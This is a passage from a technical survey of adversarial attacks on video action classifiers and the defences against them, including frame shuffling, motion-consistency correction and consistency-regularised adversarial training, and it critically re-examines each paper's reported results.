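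For sparse attacks, the temporal defence rebuilds each frame from the previous one. It divides the frame into patches, finds the most similar patch in the previous frame for each, and stores only the displacement and a coarsely rounded version of the remaining difference. If the previous frame is clean, rounding tends to remove the perturbation and leave the clean patch. In a dense attack, the previous frame is also perturbed, so the spatial defence instead passes each frame through ComDefend, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

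The table gives accuracies (%) on UCF-101.

| Classifier and videos | No defence | Spatial | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM, clean | 78 | 66 | 76 |
| CNN+LSTM, sparse attack | 31 | 55 | 64 |
| C3D, clean | 89 | 81 | 88 |
| C3D, dense attack | 59 | 73 | 59 |

The temporal defence barely affects clean videos and works well when clean frames are available to copy from. As expected, it does nothing against the dense attack.

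The detector that chooses between them is much weaker. At the chosen thresholds, Jia and colleagues report a precision of 68% and a recall of 88% for telling attacked videos from clean ones. If the test set contained equal numbers of each, the detector wrongly flagged about 41% of the clean videos. They describe a set of 500 clean and 1,000 attacked videos, but the precision and recall they report at their lowest threshold would then require 688 false alarms, more than the number of clean videos. For telling dense attacks from sparse ones, precision was 58% and recall 75%, so the detector labelled about 54% of sparse attacks as dense. Labelling every attacked video as dense would have given a slightly higher F1 score, the measure combining precision and recall that they used to choose the threshold.

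The PAT paper's comparison lists an AUC of 77% for this detector. The best F1 score in Jia and colleagues' own paper is also 77%, so the figure may not be an AUC.

On a mixture of 500 clean videos and 1,000 successfully attacked ones, the full system raised accuracy from 26% to 48%. The spatial defence alone reached 44%, so detection and the choice of treatment added only four points. The initial 26% was 390 correct answers, all on clean videos. If the full system still got those right, it recovered the correct label for about a third of the attacked videos.

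Lo and Patel note that Jia and colleagues evaluated their method only against black-box attacks. No attack in these experiments took the detector or the denoisers into account. The exception index would be easy to fool because it measures disagreement between labels, not whether they are correct. If an attack gave every frame the same wrong label, the index would be zero and the system would pass the video straight to the classifier.

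### Shuffling the frames

Temporal shuffling is meant to disrupt the perturbation without detecting it. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They found that action classifiers depend on the order of frames much less than one might expect.

They tested four classifiers on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four labelled correctly. When they replaced each clip with copies of just one of its frames, accuracy stayed between 62.3% and 69.4%, even though nothing moved. A horse and a stable, for example, are often enough to recognise riding. Adversarial perturbations were far more sensitive to this replacement, since a perturbation made for one frame has little effect in another frame's position. I-FGSM with a budget of 4/255 reduced I3D's accuracy to 0.3%, but repeating a single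 attacked frame throughout the clip raised it to 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% for clean frames treated the same way.

The defence rearranges the video with two settings, h₁ and h₂:

1. Start at the first position, t = 1.
2. Choose a random starting point within h₁ frames of t, but not t itself.
3. Copy h₂ consecutive frames from there into positions t, t + 1 and so on.
4. Move t forward by h₂ and repeat until the new video is full.

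If h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, for example, positions 10 to 12 might receive frames 14 to 16. Some frames can appear twice and others not at all, but copying short runs preserves local movement. The system makes ten shuffled versions of each video and combines the classifier's results.

Hwang and colleagues compared shuffling with two image defences. *Randomised smoothing* adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common label. *Denoised smoothing* also cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. The table gives accuracies (%) under I-FGSM at 4/255.

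| Classifier | No defence | Randomised smoothing | Denoised smoothing | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3 | 44.4 | 60.1 | 94.1 |
| SlowFast | 2.3 | 45.7 | 51.5 | 89.1 |
| ir-CSN | 8.3 | 51.7 | 67.6 | 70.3 |
| X3D | 1.8 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 37.6 |

Shuffling also lowered accuracy on clean videos less (to between 88.1% and 97.7%) than randomised smoothing did (to between 75.8% and 80.9%). Shuffling did badly on X3D, probably because perturbations against that network still work when moved to a nearby frame.

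The comparison leaves out the main attraction of randomised smoothing, which is that it can come with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label has probability p over all possible noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change that label, where p is above one half and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but on video it covers very little. Hwang and colleagues used σ = 0.06. Even with p = 0.99, R is about 0.14 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack that changes all 4.8 million values of a 32-frame clip by 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 34, some 250 times larger. More noise would extend the guarantee, but this amount already costs I3D 22 points of clean accuracy.

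### Why shuffling failed against informed attackers

The attacks in the table did not take shuffling into account. The first version of Hwang and colleagues' paper reported an attack with EOT, under which I3D kept 97.6% accuracy with shuffling. They suggested that there were too many possible frame orders for EOT to cover. But plain I-FGSM lowered accuracy further, to 94.1%, so the EOT attack must have failed. It was also weaker than plain I-FGSM on the undefended network, leaving 5.5% accuracy instead of 0.3%.

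In their revised 2023 paper, Hwang and colleagues combine I-FGSM and EOT properly. Accuracy with shuffling falls to 0.6% for I3D and 2.6% for SlowFast, almost the same as with no defence. They write that defending against this attack "remains challenging". Shuffling still helped against one-frame and flickering attacks with EOT.

In the VideoPure paper, Jiang and colleagues found a similarly large drop in accuracy. With shuffling, the non-local network was 84.1% accurate on UCF-101 under PGD but 12.87% accurate under PGD with BPDA. On their 101 test videos, that is a fall from 85 correct answers to 13, four more than the undefended classifier got under PGD.

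BPDA failed against VideoPure, but a very crude version of it is enough to defeat frame shuffling. This version treats the shuffled video as the original, so the gradient for a frame can end up on one of its neighbours. Over many steps, with a new random order each time, the attack probably finds changes that raise the loss in almost any order. Shuffling also doesn't hide gradients, because it only copies frames and an attacker can send each gradient back to the frame it came from.

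Shuffling the frames would also leave the pattern that defeats PAT intact, because that perturbation is the same in every frame. Ordinary PGD produces perturbations that are sensitive to frame order because nothing in its objective favors ones that work in any order. The sensitivity that Hwang and colleagues discovered is therefore a property of one attack, not of adversarial perturbations in general.

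### Correcting the video until the motion fits

*Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, by Zhang, Mao and colleagues, changes the pixels instead of the frame order. A network called RAFT estimates the optical flow between neighbouring frames, and a version of I3D labels the action from the flow alone. An attack on the pixels can therefore succeed only by corrupting the flow, which then no longer matches the change from one frame to the next.

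The defence measures this mismatch. With $f_t$ for the estimated flow between frames $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, the motion-consistency loss is

$$L_{MC}(X)=\sum_t\big\|\mathrm{warp}(x_{t+1},f_t)-x_t\big\|_1+\lambda L_{smooth}$$

The first term warps each frame back onto its predecessor and adds up the differences in brightness and colour. The second penalises abrupt changes in the flow, except at edges in the picture, where objects can move differently from their background. The defence then looks for a small correction r that lowers the loss:

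$$r^*=\arg\min_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon_r}L_{MC}(X+r)$$

The defence uses PGD with a different goal. Each of its 20 steps recomputes the flow, changes every pixel value by 2 in the direction that improves consistency, and clips the total correction to 12. The limit is necessary because a video of a single colour would have a loss of zero. The defence needs neither labels nor attacked training videos.

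Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 clips from each dataset. Figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | UCF-101, no defence | UCF-101, corrected | HMDB-51, no defence | HMDB-51, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 84.0 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 14.7 | 78.5 | 8.8 | 59.5 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 10.5 | 73.9 | 7.9 | 53.9 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 6.2 | 54.5 | 5.2 | 40.8 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 2.4 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 57.9 |

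Correction restores most of the lost accuracy and barely reduces accuracy on clean videos. However, these results are for gray-box attacks, and the last row covers only the PGD part of AutoAttack, not the gradient-free search. The PGD part was run for ten iterations with two loss functions.

The defence also raised accuracy under the flickering attack from 34.0% to 79.5% on 200 clips. Flicker hardly disturbs the optical flow, because shapes stay easy to match when a whole frame changes colour. The loss is still high because the warped frame has the wrong colour, and the correction reduces this colour shift. Under an attack on one frame, the correction raised accuracy from 34.3% to 76.6%, but uniform random noise alone raised it to 59.1%, so that attack was already fragile.

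Zhang and colleagues also took care in computing the gradients used to attack the undefended system. RAFT refines its estimate in 12 repeated steps, and PGD through all 12 left accuracy above 20% at 8/255. Computing gradients through only two steps, while still classifying with 12, lowered accuracy to 10.5%, which shows that part of the apparent robustness had come from poor gradients.

### Three attacks that know about the correction

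Zhang and colleagues then designed three adaptive attacks, each with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on 200 UCF-101 clips. The last column gives results for a stronger version of the defence, which also checks the flow backwards in time and between frames half a clip apart.

| What the attack does | No defence | Corrected | Corrected, more checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the classifier's loss while keeping the motion-consistency loss low | 28.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
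| Raises the classifier's loss while changing the flow as little as possible | 64.5 | 68.5 | 72.5 |
| Runs the correction and uses BPDA for its gradient | 18.5 | 20.5 | 25.5 |

An attacker who also optimises for consistency lowers accuracy with the defence only moderately, from 73.9% under plain PGD to 65.0%. The extra goal also weakens the attack on the undefended classifier, leaving it with 28.0% accuracy instead of 10.5%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a dilemma for attackers, who must either ignore the defence and fail against it or account for it and weaken their attack.

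The attack that preserves the flow is weaker evidence than it seems, because this classifier takes only flow as input. An attacker who leaves the flow unchanged cannot change the classifier's output, but the same attack might work well on a classifier that takes the frames directly.

BPDA lets the attacker avoid the dilemma, because it doesn't need the video to look consistent. It runs the whole correction at each step and searches for a perturbation that still works afterwards, which reduces accuracy to 20.5%. On the same attacked videos, the corrected system is only two points, or four clips, more accurate than the undefended one. With the additional checks, the difference is seven points.

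Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence remains robust under strong adaptive attacks. Comparing each system under the attack that lowers its accuracy most gives the best support for this conclusion. The undefended classifier has 10.5% accuracy under PGD, and the defended one has 20.5% or 25.5% under BPDA. This gain of 10 to 15 points is useful, but much smaller than the 63-point gain in the gray-box test.

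Even that gain may shrink under a better attack. BPDA leaves out how the correction changes when the video changes. The correction is an optimisation, like the image purifier CLIPure, which failed completely against an attack that included this effect. The exact gradient would be slow to compute here, because a single forward pass on a 64-frame clip took 17.6 seconds and 27 gigabytes of memory, and the correction repeats a less demanding version of that pass 20 times. These demands are also a problem for anyone who wants to use the defence on more than a few videos.

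### Temporal coherence as a defence against corruption

Another approach leaves the video unchanged and adjusts the classifier to it. *Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, TeCo. Later papers often cite TeCo as an adversarial defence, but it was designed for natural corruption and tested on that.

TeCo updates a trained classifier on unlabelled test videos by minimising two losses. The entropy loss uses frames spread over the whole video, and is low when the classifier gives most of its probability to one class:

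$$L_{ent}=-\sum_{n=1}^{K}p_n\log p_n$$

The coherence loss uses consecutive frames and compares the features that the classifier's early layers produce for them:

$$L_{att\text{-}co}=\sum_t\big\|h(z)^t-h(z)^{t-i}\big\|_1$$

Here z holds those features, i is the gap between the frames, and h is an attention module that gives more weight to the parts of the video that change slowly. The features of a still background should stay steady, but those of a bungee jumper approaching the ground should change. The total loss is $L_{ent}+\beta L_{att\text{-}co}$, where β sets the balance between the two terms. TeCo updates all the weights in the early layers but only the normalisation layers in the later ones, which limits the damage to what the network has already learned.

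Yi and colleagues tested TeCo on Kinetics and Something-Something V2 videos with 12 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, weather, compression and transmission errors, at five levels of severity. TeCo raised average accuracy by 6.5 points on Kinetics and 4.1 on Something-Something V2. Tent, an image method that minimises entropy alone, raised it by 1.9 and 0.9. These gains support TeCo as a defence against poor video quality but are not evidence about attacks.

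There is reason to doubt that these methods would carry over to adversarial attacks. Rain or blur usually makes a classifier less certain, so lowering the entropy can help it settle on the right class, but an attack usually makes it certain of the wrong one. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, attacked videos often receive their wrong label with a confidence of 1.00, so the entropy is already close to zero and minimising it further can only reinforce the mistake. The coherence loss might still help, but only against perturbations that make the features jump between frames. Updating the weights also lets an attacker submit videos that could change how the system classifies later ones.

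### Attacks that respect consistency

All these methods assume that an attack disturbs the agreement between frames, and some attacks do so on purpose. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) introduces a universal perturbation that makes the features of neighbouring frames as dissimilar as possible, and uses only image models to create it. Lu and colleagues add a similar term to their attack on video foundation models. With $z_t$ for the features of attacked frame t, the attack tries to raise

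$$L_{TC}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(z_t,z_{t+1})\big)$$

which grows as the features of successive frames point in more different directions. Breaking consistency evidently helps an attack transfer to other models, and it should also make the attack easier to detect with a method such as AdvIT.

But an attacker who expects a consistency check can choose an attack that the check is likely to miss. StyleFool's new colours can follow an object from frame to frame as naturally as the original colours did, and U3D's noise can vary gradually over time. The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues resembles the changing light in ordinary videos, so a detector strict enough to catch a slow version would also flag many clean clips.

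*ReToMe-VA* (2024) presents an attack that uses a video diffusion model to alter inconspicuous details. Compared with other attacks that change a video's appearance, it produced videos with the best scores for smooth motion and lack of flicker. This shows that an attack can succeed without obvious flicker, but the scores only measure how natural the videos look, so a detector that compares a model's outputs could still detect the attack.

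The flow estimator is another weak point, because AdvIT and motion correction both rely on a neural network to estimate flow, and that network can itself be attacked. Such attacks usually leave visible damage in the estimated flow. The attack in *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, Talker and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this damage by corrupting the flow of one chosen object, such as a car or a pedestrian, while keeping the flow elsewhere close to the original. A check that averages over the whole frame could easily miss such a change.

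Adding a further defence to protect the flow estimator may weaken it. *Detection Defenses* (2024) examines two methods that find suspicious patches in a frame and remove them before the network estimates the flow. When patches were designed to counter these methods, the methods made every flow network tested except FlowNetC less robust. They also made the flow less accurate on scenes with no attack.

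## Training the model to be consistent across frames and perturbations

A defender can train a video classifier to be consistent by adding a penalty whenever it gives different outputs for two versions of the same video. The penalty applies only during training and its effect stays in the weights, so there is no separate consistency check for an attacker to study and bypass. Gradient masking is still possible, because a network can also satisfy the penalty by making its gradients misleading.

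Two video defences train the model to be consistent across frames and perturbations. VFAT-WS makes fast, one-step adversarial training more robust, and J-TLAT protects models that send each clip to one of several expert networks. Songping Wang is the first author of both papers.

### A penalty on disagreement

Most consistency training minimises a classification loss plus a weighted penalty:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(F(X_1;\theta),y\big)+\beta\,D\big(F(X_1;\theta),\,F(X_2;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

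X₁ and X₂ are two versions of the same video, D measures how much the network's outputs for them differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The classification loss is needed because a network that gave every video the same output would have a penalty of zero.

A common choice for D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions P and Q with their average M:

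$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Suppose a network with two classes assigns the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean video. The penalty is 0.10 if an attack lowers that probability to 50%, and 0.37 if the attack lowers it to 10%.

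The choice of versions to compare matters as much as the choice of D. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) made two random augmentations of each CIFAR-10 image, such as different crops, and added to adversarial training a Jensen–Shannon penalty on differences between the model's predictions for the two. The penalty raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.2% to 56.4% when they attacked both versions before comparing them, but lowered it to 53.1% when they attacked neither and 53.2% when they attacked only one.

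These penalties compare predictions for whole images or clips, not for neighbouring frames. *Single-frame Regularization for Temporally Stable CNNs* (2019) uses a penalty that acts on time more directly. It trains networks that turn one image into another so that their output does not flicker from frame to frame. A video classifier usually gives one prediction per clip, so it has no sequence of outputs to compare.

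### How VFAT-WS makes its two versions

Like FMVP, VFAT-WS starts from the idea that adversarial perturbations lie mostly in the fine detail, while broad shapes are what mainly identify an action. Wang and colleagues therefore make the fine detail unreliable during training. One training step runs as follows:

1. Blur each frame with a Gaussian filter. The blurred frame is the low-frequency part, and what the blur removes is the high-frequency part.
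2. Shift the high-frequency part several frames along the clip and add it back to the unshifted low-frequency part. This gives the weak version, W.
3. Make a strong version, S, with a wider blur and a longer shift, and mix in detail from other videos.
4. Attack each version with a single PGD step from a random starting point, which gives perturbations δ_W and δ_S.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss below.

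$$0.8\Big[\mathrm{JS}\big(F(W+\delta_W),F(W)\big)+0.8\,\mathrm{JS}\big(F(S+\delta_S),F(W)\big)\Big]+0.2\,L_{CE}$$

The cross-entropy loss L_CE is computed on the weak version with and without its perturbation. The strong version appears only in the penalty, which pulls the network's prediction for it towards the prediction for the unattacked weak version. Cross-entropy can outweigh the penalties despite the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, because a network guessing evenly among 101 classes has a cross-entropy of 4.6, far above the largest possible Jensen–Shannon divergence.

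In the weak version of a clip of someone swinging a bat, the blurred arm is in the right place, but its sharp edges come from another moment. A still background barely changes, because its fine detail is the same in every frame. The network therefore learns not to depend on exact agreement between fine detail and broad shape in moving parts of the picture.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step adversarial training is fast, but it can suddenly stop protecting the model against stronger attacks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called this *catastrophic overfitting*. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against FGSM at 8/255, classified 85.2% of clean images correctly but none under 50-step PGD. Starting the training attack from a random point raised accuracy under PGD to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 returned it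 to zero.

The collapse can take less than an epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at one point, so it finds a damaging perturbation only if the gradient stays roughly the same across the whole perturbation budget. After the collapse, the gradient changed so much over short distances that FGSM missed perturbations that PGD could find.

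They also found that a random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. A fixed step of 7/255 with no randomness worked almost as well, at 45.4% compared with 45.6%. When they trained and tested at a budget of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches while a model's robustness collapsed. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along a straight path from the robust weights to the collapsed ones, so minimizing it did almost nothing to move the weights back. Even a three-step PGD test did not detect the collapse, with measured robust accuracy rising to 86%.

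Consistency penalties reduce the risk of collapse but don't remove it. Pan's method had two, and it still collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. Pan prevented this by keeping a running average of the weights and returning to it whenever accuracy under PGD dropped on validation images.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, found similar instability in NuAT, a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and attacked outputs. On CIFAR-10, NuAT reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 50.5% of multi-step training with weight averaging, and took less than half the time to train. On CIFAR-100, it reached 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for the multi-step method.

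### Whether VFAT-WS prevents the collapse

Wang and colleagues address catastrophic overfitting with the random start, the altered fine detail and the consistency penalties. Their final networks keep 25% to 38% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, so they had not collapsed.

But their one-step baseline did not collapse either. It scored about 20% under the same attack without the altered detail or the penalties. The experiments therefore show that VFAT-WS improves one-step training, but not that it prevents collapse.

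The VFAT-WS training runs may have been too short for a collapse to occur. According to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. VFAT-WS trains for 40 epochs, and an epoch of UCF-101 has far fewer weight updates than an epoch of CIFAR-10. If VFAT-WS uses all 9,537 training videos in batches of 60, the run has about 6,400 updates, compared with about 27,000 for 70 epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

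Wang and colleagues also plot accuracy during training, but they measure it under FGSM. The one-step baseline's accuracy declines, and VFAT-WS's declines less. Catastrophic overfitting should raise accuracy under FGSM, so the decline looks more like *robust overfitting*, which *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes as a gradual loss of robustness rather than a sudden fall to nearly zero. A plot of accuracy under a long PGD attack, over several longer runs, would show whether VFAT-WS is stable.

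### Accuracy and training time

The table compares VFAT-WS with VFAT-S, a simpler version that trains on the strongly altered videos with one PGD step. All networks were trained at 8/255 and attacked at 16/255. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Clean: VFAT-S | Clean: VFAT-WS | PGD: VFAT-S | PGD: VFAT-WS | AutoAttack: VFAT-S | AutoAttack: VFAT-WS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
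| UCF-101, 3D ResNet-18 | 45.3 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 41.0 | 28.6 | 31.3 |
| UCF-101, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 25.7 | 37.6 |
| UCF-101, Video Swin | 63.7 | 61.7 | 36.3 | 41.2 | 23.7 | 37.3 |
| HMDB-51, 3D ResNet-18 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 26.4 | 28.5 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| HMDB-51, 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 23.0 | 25.5 |
| HMDB-51, Video Swin | 47.2 | 48.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 29.4 | 31.0 |

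In every row, VFAT-WS is more accurate than VFAT-S under both attacks and more accurate than multi-step adversarial training under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is about the same as that of VFAT-S on average. But these classifiers are weak even without a defense. With ordinary training, the 3D ResNet-18 labels only 51.1% of clean UCF-101 videos correctly, compared with 76.9% for the undefended 3D ResNet-18 in the OUDefend experiments.

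The AutoAttack scores are more trustworthy than the PGD scores. At 10/255, the 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 scores 44.3% under PGD on UCF-101, slightly above its clean accuracy of 44.2%. Some baselines on HMDB-51 score over ten points higher under PGD than on clean videos, so the PGD attack or the clean test was probably faulty.

The main result is an average of 41.05% over nine other attacks, for the 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 on UCF-101. These attacks include occlusion, framing, salt-and-pepper noise, frame saliency, masked PGD and TT. VFAT-WS averages 36.6% with the 3D ResNet-18 and 41.5% with Video Swin on the same dataset, and between 30.7% and 34.6% on HMDB-51.

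The 41.05% average may not be strictly comparable with the other methods' scores. Nearly all the UCF-101 percentages in the paper correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 910 videos, but six of the nine scores behind this average do not. Those six may come from several runs or a different set of videos.

The advertised speed-up of "nearly 490%" is relative to OUDefend, which took 236 minutes, while VFAT-WS took 40. Multi-step adversarial training of the same network, the usual alternative, took 99 minutes, so VFAT-WS is about 2.5 times as fast. VFAT-S took 23 minutes because it attacks one version of each video instead of two.

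### What the consistency term adds

Comparing VFAT-S with VFAT-WS comes closest to isolating the effect of the penalty on disagreement. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, VFAT-WS leads by 6.5 points on average, but the lead ranges from 1.6 points for Video Swin on HMDB-51 to 13.5 for the same network on UCF-101. With 910 test videos, the two largest leads are much too big to be sampling error. The 2.7-point lead for the 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101 amounts to 25 videos, which chance could explain if the two networks gave different results on a fifth of the test set.

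VFAT-WS differs from VFAT-S in more than the penalty. It classifies weak versions instead of strong ones and processes more videos per update, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Wang and colleagues' tests of the weighting isolate it better. Moving weight from the classification loss to the penalties generally improved both clean and robust accuracy, with the best balance at 0.8.

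They also compared ways of measuring disagreement, using the 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about 32% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 30% with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 28% with cosine similarity. Adding the divergence to the attack's objective did not help.

It remains unclear whether VFAT-WS compares the right versions of the input. It attacks only one of the two versions in each comparison, an arrangement that lowered robustness in Tack and colleagues' image experiments. Pan argues that the penalty should compare the attacked input with the clean one. In one-step training, a penalty that instead used the attack's random starting point as the reference destroyed robustness, because the network could lower the penalty by flattening the gradient the attack used. Tack and colleagues trained with ten-step attacks, which may explain the disagreement. VFAT-WS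 is closer to Pan's arrangement, but a version that attacks both inputs would be easy to test.

### Experts, a router and a way to attack them

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, apply a different penalty to *mixture-of-experts* models. In these models, a small network called the router processes each clip and sends it to one of several larger networks, the experts. The main tests use four 3D ResNets as experts. Only one expert runs per clip, so classification takes about 62% less computation than in the dense comparison network.

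An attacker can also target the router. A perturbation can send a clip to an expert that handles it badly and fool that expert at the same time. Wang and colleagues' joint attack does this by favouring the expert with the lowest router confidence. It reduced the accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model with ordinary adversarial training to 4.95% on UCF-101 at 8/255, compared with 22.09% under PGD on the whole model.

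### The Lipschitz penalty and the three stages

A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Training can't measure this over all inputs, so J-TLAT uses the ratio for the perturbation that the attack has just found:

$$L_{Lip}=\frac{\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

The function g can be the router, an expert or the whole model. If a perturbation of length 10 moves the output by 5, the penalty is 0.25, and if it moves the output by 10, the penalty is 1. The attack is designed to raise both this ratio and the classification loss, and training is designed to lower them. In practice, J-TLAT divides one mean squared error by another, which differs from this formula only by a constant factor.

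The penalty applies to the experts' scores before they become probabilities, so dividing all the scores by ten would reduce it a hundredfold without changing any predicted label. The classification loss discourages this, but a low measured ratio does not by itself prove robustness, and it guarantees nothing about perturbations that the attack didn't find.

Each epoch of J-TLAT has three stages:

1. **Router.** Attack the router to change its choice of expert, then train it to keep the choice it made for the clean clip.
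2. **Weak experts.** Attack the router again and find the two experts it now ranks highest. Attack these experts and train them on the results, each weighted by the router's preference for it.
3. **Whole model.** Attack and train the router and experts together.

All three stages add the Lipschitz penalty to a classification loss. Calling an expert "weak" is partly an assumption, since Wang and colleagues only speculate that, for a given clip, the experts in which the router has little confidence are more vulnerable.

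### Results for J-TLAT

The simpler TLAT uses the same kind of attack and penalty as J-TLAT but trains only the whole model, so comparing the two shows what J-TLAT's extra stages add. The table gives accuracies (%) on UCF-101 at 8/255.

| Attack | TLAT | J-TLAT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.65 | 54.29 | 2.64 |
| PGD | 30.22 | 36.37 | 6.15 |
| AutoAttack | 22.64 | 34.29 | 11.65 |
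| Guided attack on the router | 26.37 | 51.87 | 25.50 |
| Joint attack | 9.78 | 33.96 | 24.18 |

The stages matter far more than the penalty and the new attack, at least under AutoAttack. TLAT scores only 1.2 points higher than ordinary adversarial training of the same model under AutoAttack, compared with 11 points higher under PGD. Wang and colleagues also report two PGD accuracies for ordinary adversarial training, 22.1% and 19.2%, for what appears to be the same setup. If these come from separate training runs, a difference of one or two points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

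J-TLAT performs almost as well under the joint attack as under AutoAttack, which suggests the router is no longer an easy target. The guided attack on the router lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points and does not get stronger as the perturbation budget rises to 14/255.

There are two possible explanations. The router may have learned to choose experts in a way that perturbations can't easily disrupt. Or it may send nearly every clip to the same expert, which would also satisfy the first stage's training goal. In that case, the model would be robust to routing attacks because its choice of expert barely depended on the clip. The later classification stages might prevent this, and measuring the share of clips that each expert receives would show whether they do.

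Some of the improvement could also come from extra training. J-TLAT attacks and updates parts of the model in three stages per epoch, while TLAT has one. A TLAT model trained with the same total computation would be a fairer comparison. An attack would test the router's robustness more directly if it tried each of the four experts in turn, searching for a perturbation that makes the router select that expert and makes the expert misclassify the video.

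### How much of the gain comes from time

VFAT-WS uses the order of the frames only to alter the videos. In the ablations on the 3D ResNet-18, one-step training scores about 20% under AutoAttack at 16/255. Using the weak version, which shifts detail in time, raises this to about 27%, and adding the strong version and its penalty raises it to about 32%. The weak version therefore brings more than half of the 12-point gain, but the equations for training on it also include a consistency penalty, so the time shift may not account for all seven points.

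Other ablations suggest that time has a smaller effect. Shifting the fine detail by a fixed number of frames worked better than shifting it randomly, which suggests that keeping the detail in order helps. When the penalties compared predictions with those for the original video instead of the time-shifted one, accuracy fell from about 32% to 30%.

The mixing operations worked best when they also mixed areas within the frame. The three that Wang and colleagues describe as temporal scored about 29%, while the two that combined space and time scored 31% and 32%. They did not test a purely spatial version. Fine detail from a slightly displaced copy of the same frame might disrupt the network as usefully as detail from another moment, and this approach would also work on single images.

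In J-TLAT, only the attack treats time separately. It gives each frame its own step size:

$$V_{t+1}=\beta V_t+\|\nabla_t\|_2,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\alpha\,\epsilon}{1+\log(1+\sqrt{V_t})}$$

∇ₜ is the gradient for frame t, α is a base rate, and β here sets how long earlier gradients count. Frames with a larger running total V get smaller steps. With natural logarithms, a total of 1 cuts the step to 59% of its base value, and a total of 100 to 29%.

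At 8/255, the mixture model with ordinary adversarial training had 22.09% accuracy under PGD, and using per-frame steps lowered this to 18.79%. Adding the Lipschitz term alone lowered it to 20.66%, and making both changes lowered it to 15.05%. At 14/255, the per-frame steps lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Their effect may have little to do with time, because the formula makes the steps smaller in every frame with a positive total, and PGD is sensitive to step size. To test this, Wang and colleagues would need to compare the per-frame steps with a single step size of the same average length.

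Using the full attack instead of PGD inside J-TLAT's training raised accuracy under PGD at 10/255 by 5.5 points, to 33.63%. That gain combines the effects of the per-frame steps and the Lipschitz term, so modeling time probably contributed less than 5.5 points. The three stages do not depend on frame order and would work in an image model with a router.

The Lipschitz penalty isn't specific to video either. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already used nearly the same ratio in one-step training on images. Its version uses the attack's random starting point in place of the clean image and also compares the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 44.2% to 54.3% under 50-step PGD and from 42.4% to 48.1% under AutoAttack.

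## How the defences fare in other groups' tests

Defences are usually retested by researchers who have built a rival and want a comparison. These researchers have good reason to tune their own method and little reason to tune older ones, so a poor score may reflect a careless rerun or a weak defence. Of the four studies that supply most of the results below, only VCR-Bench, by Plinskiy and colleagues, does not propose a new defence.

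None of the reruns reproduces the small but steady lead OUDefend had in its own paper. AdvIT missed most of the attacks it faced, and frame shuffling gave almost no protection against iterative gradient attacks. AAT does better than plain adversarial training against some attacks but not others.

### Black-box attacks on C3D and I3D

Song and colleagues tested seven older defences on the same videos they used to test SECVID. These videos all came from black-box attacks and had already fooled the unprotected classifiers.

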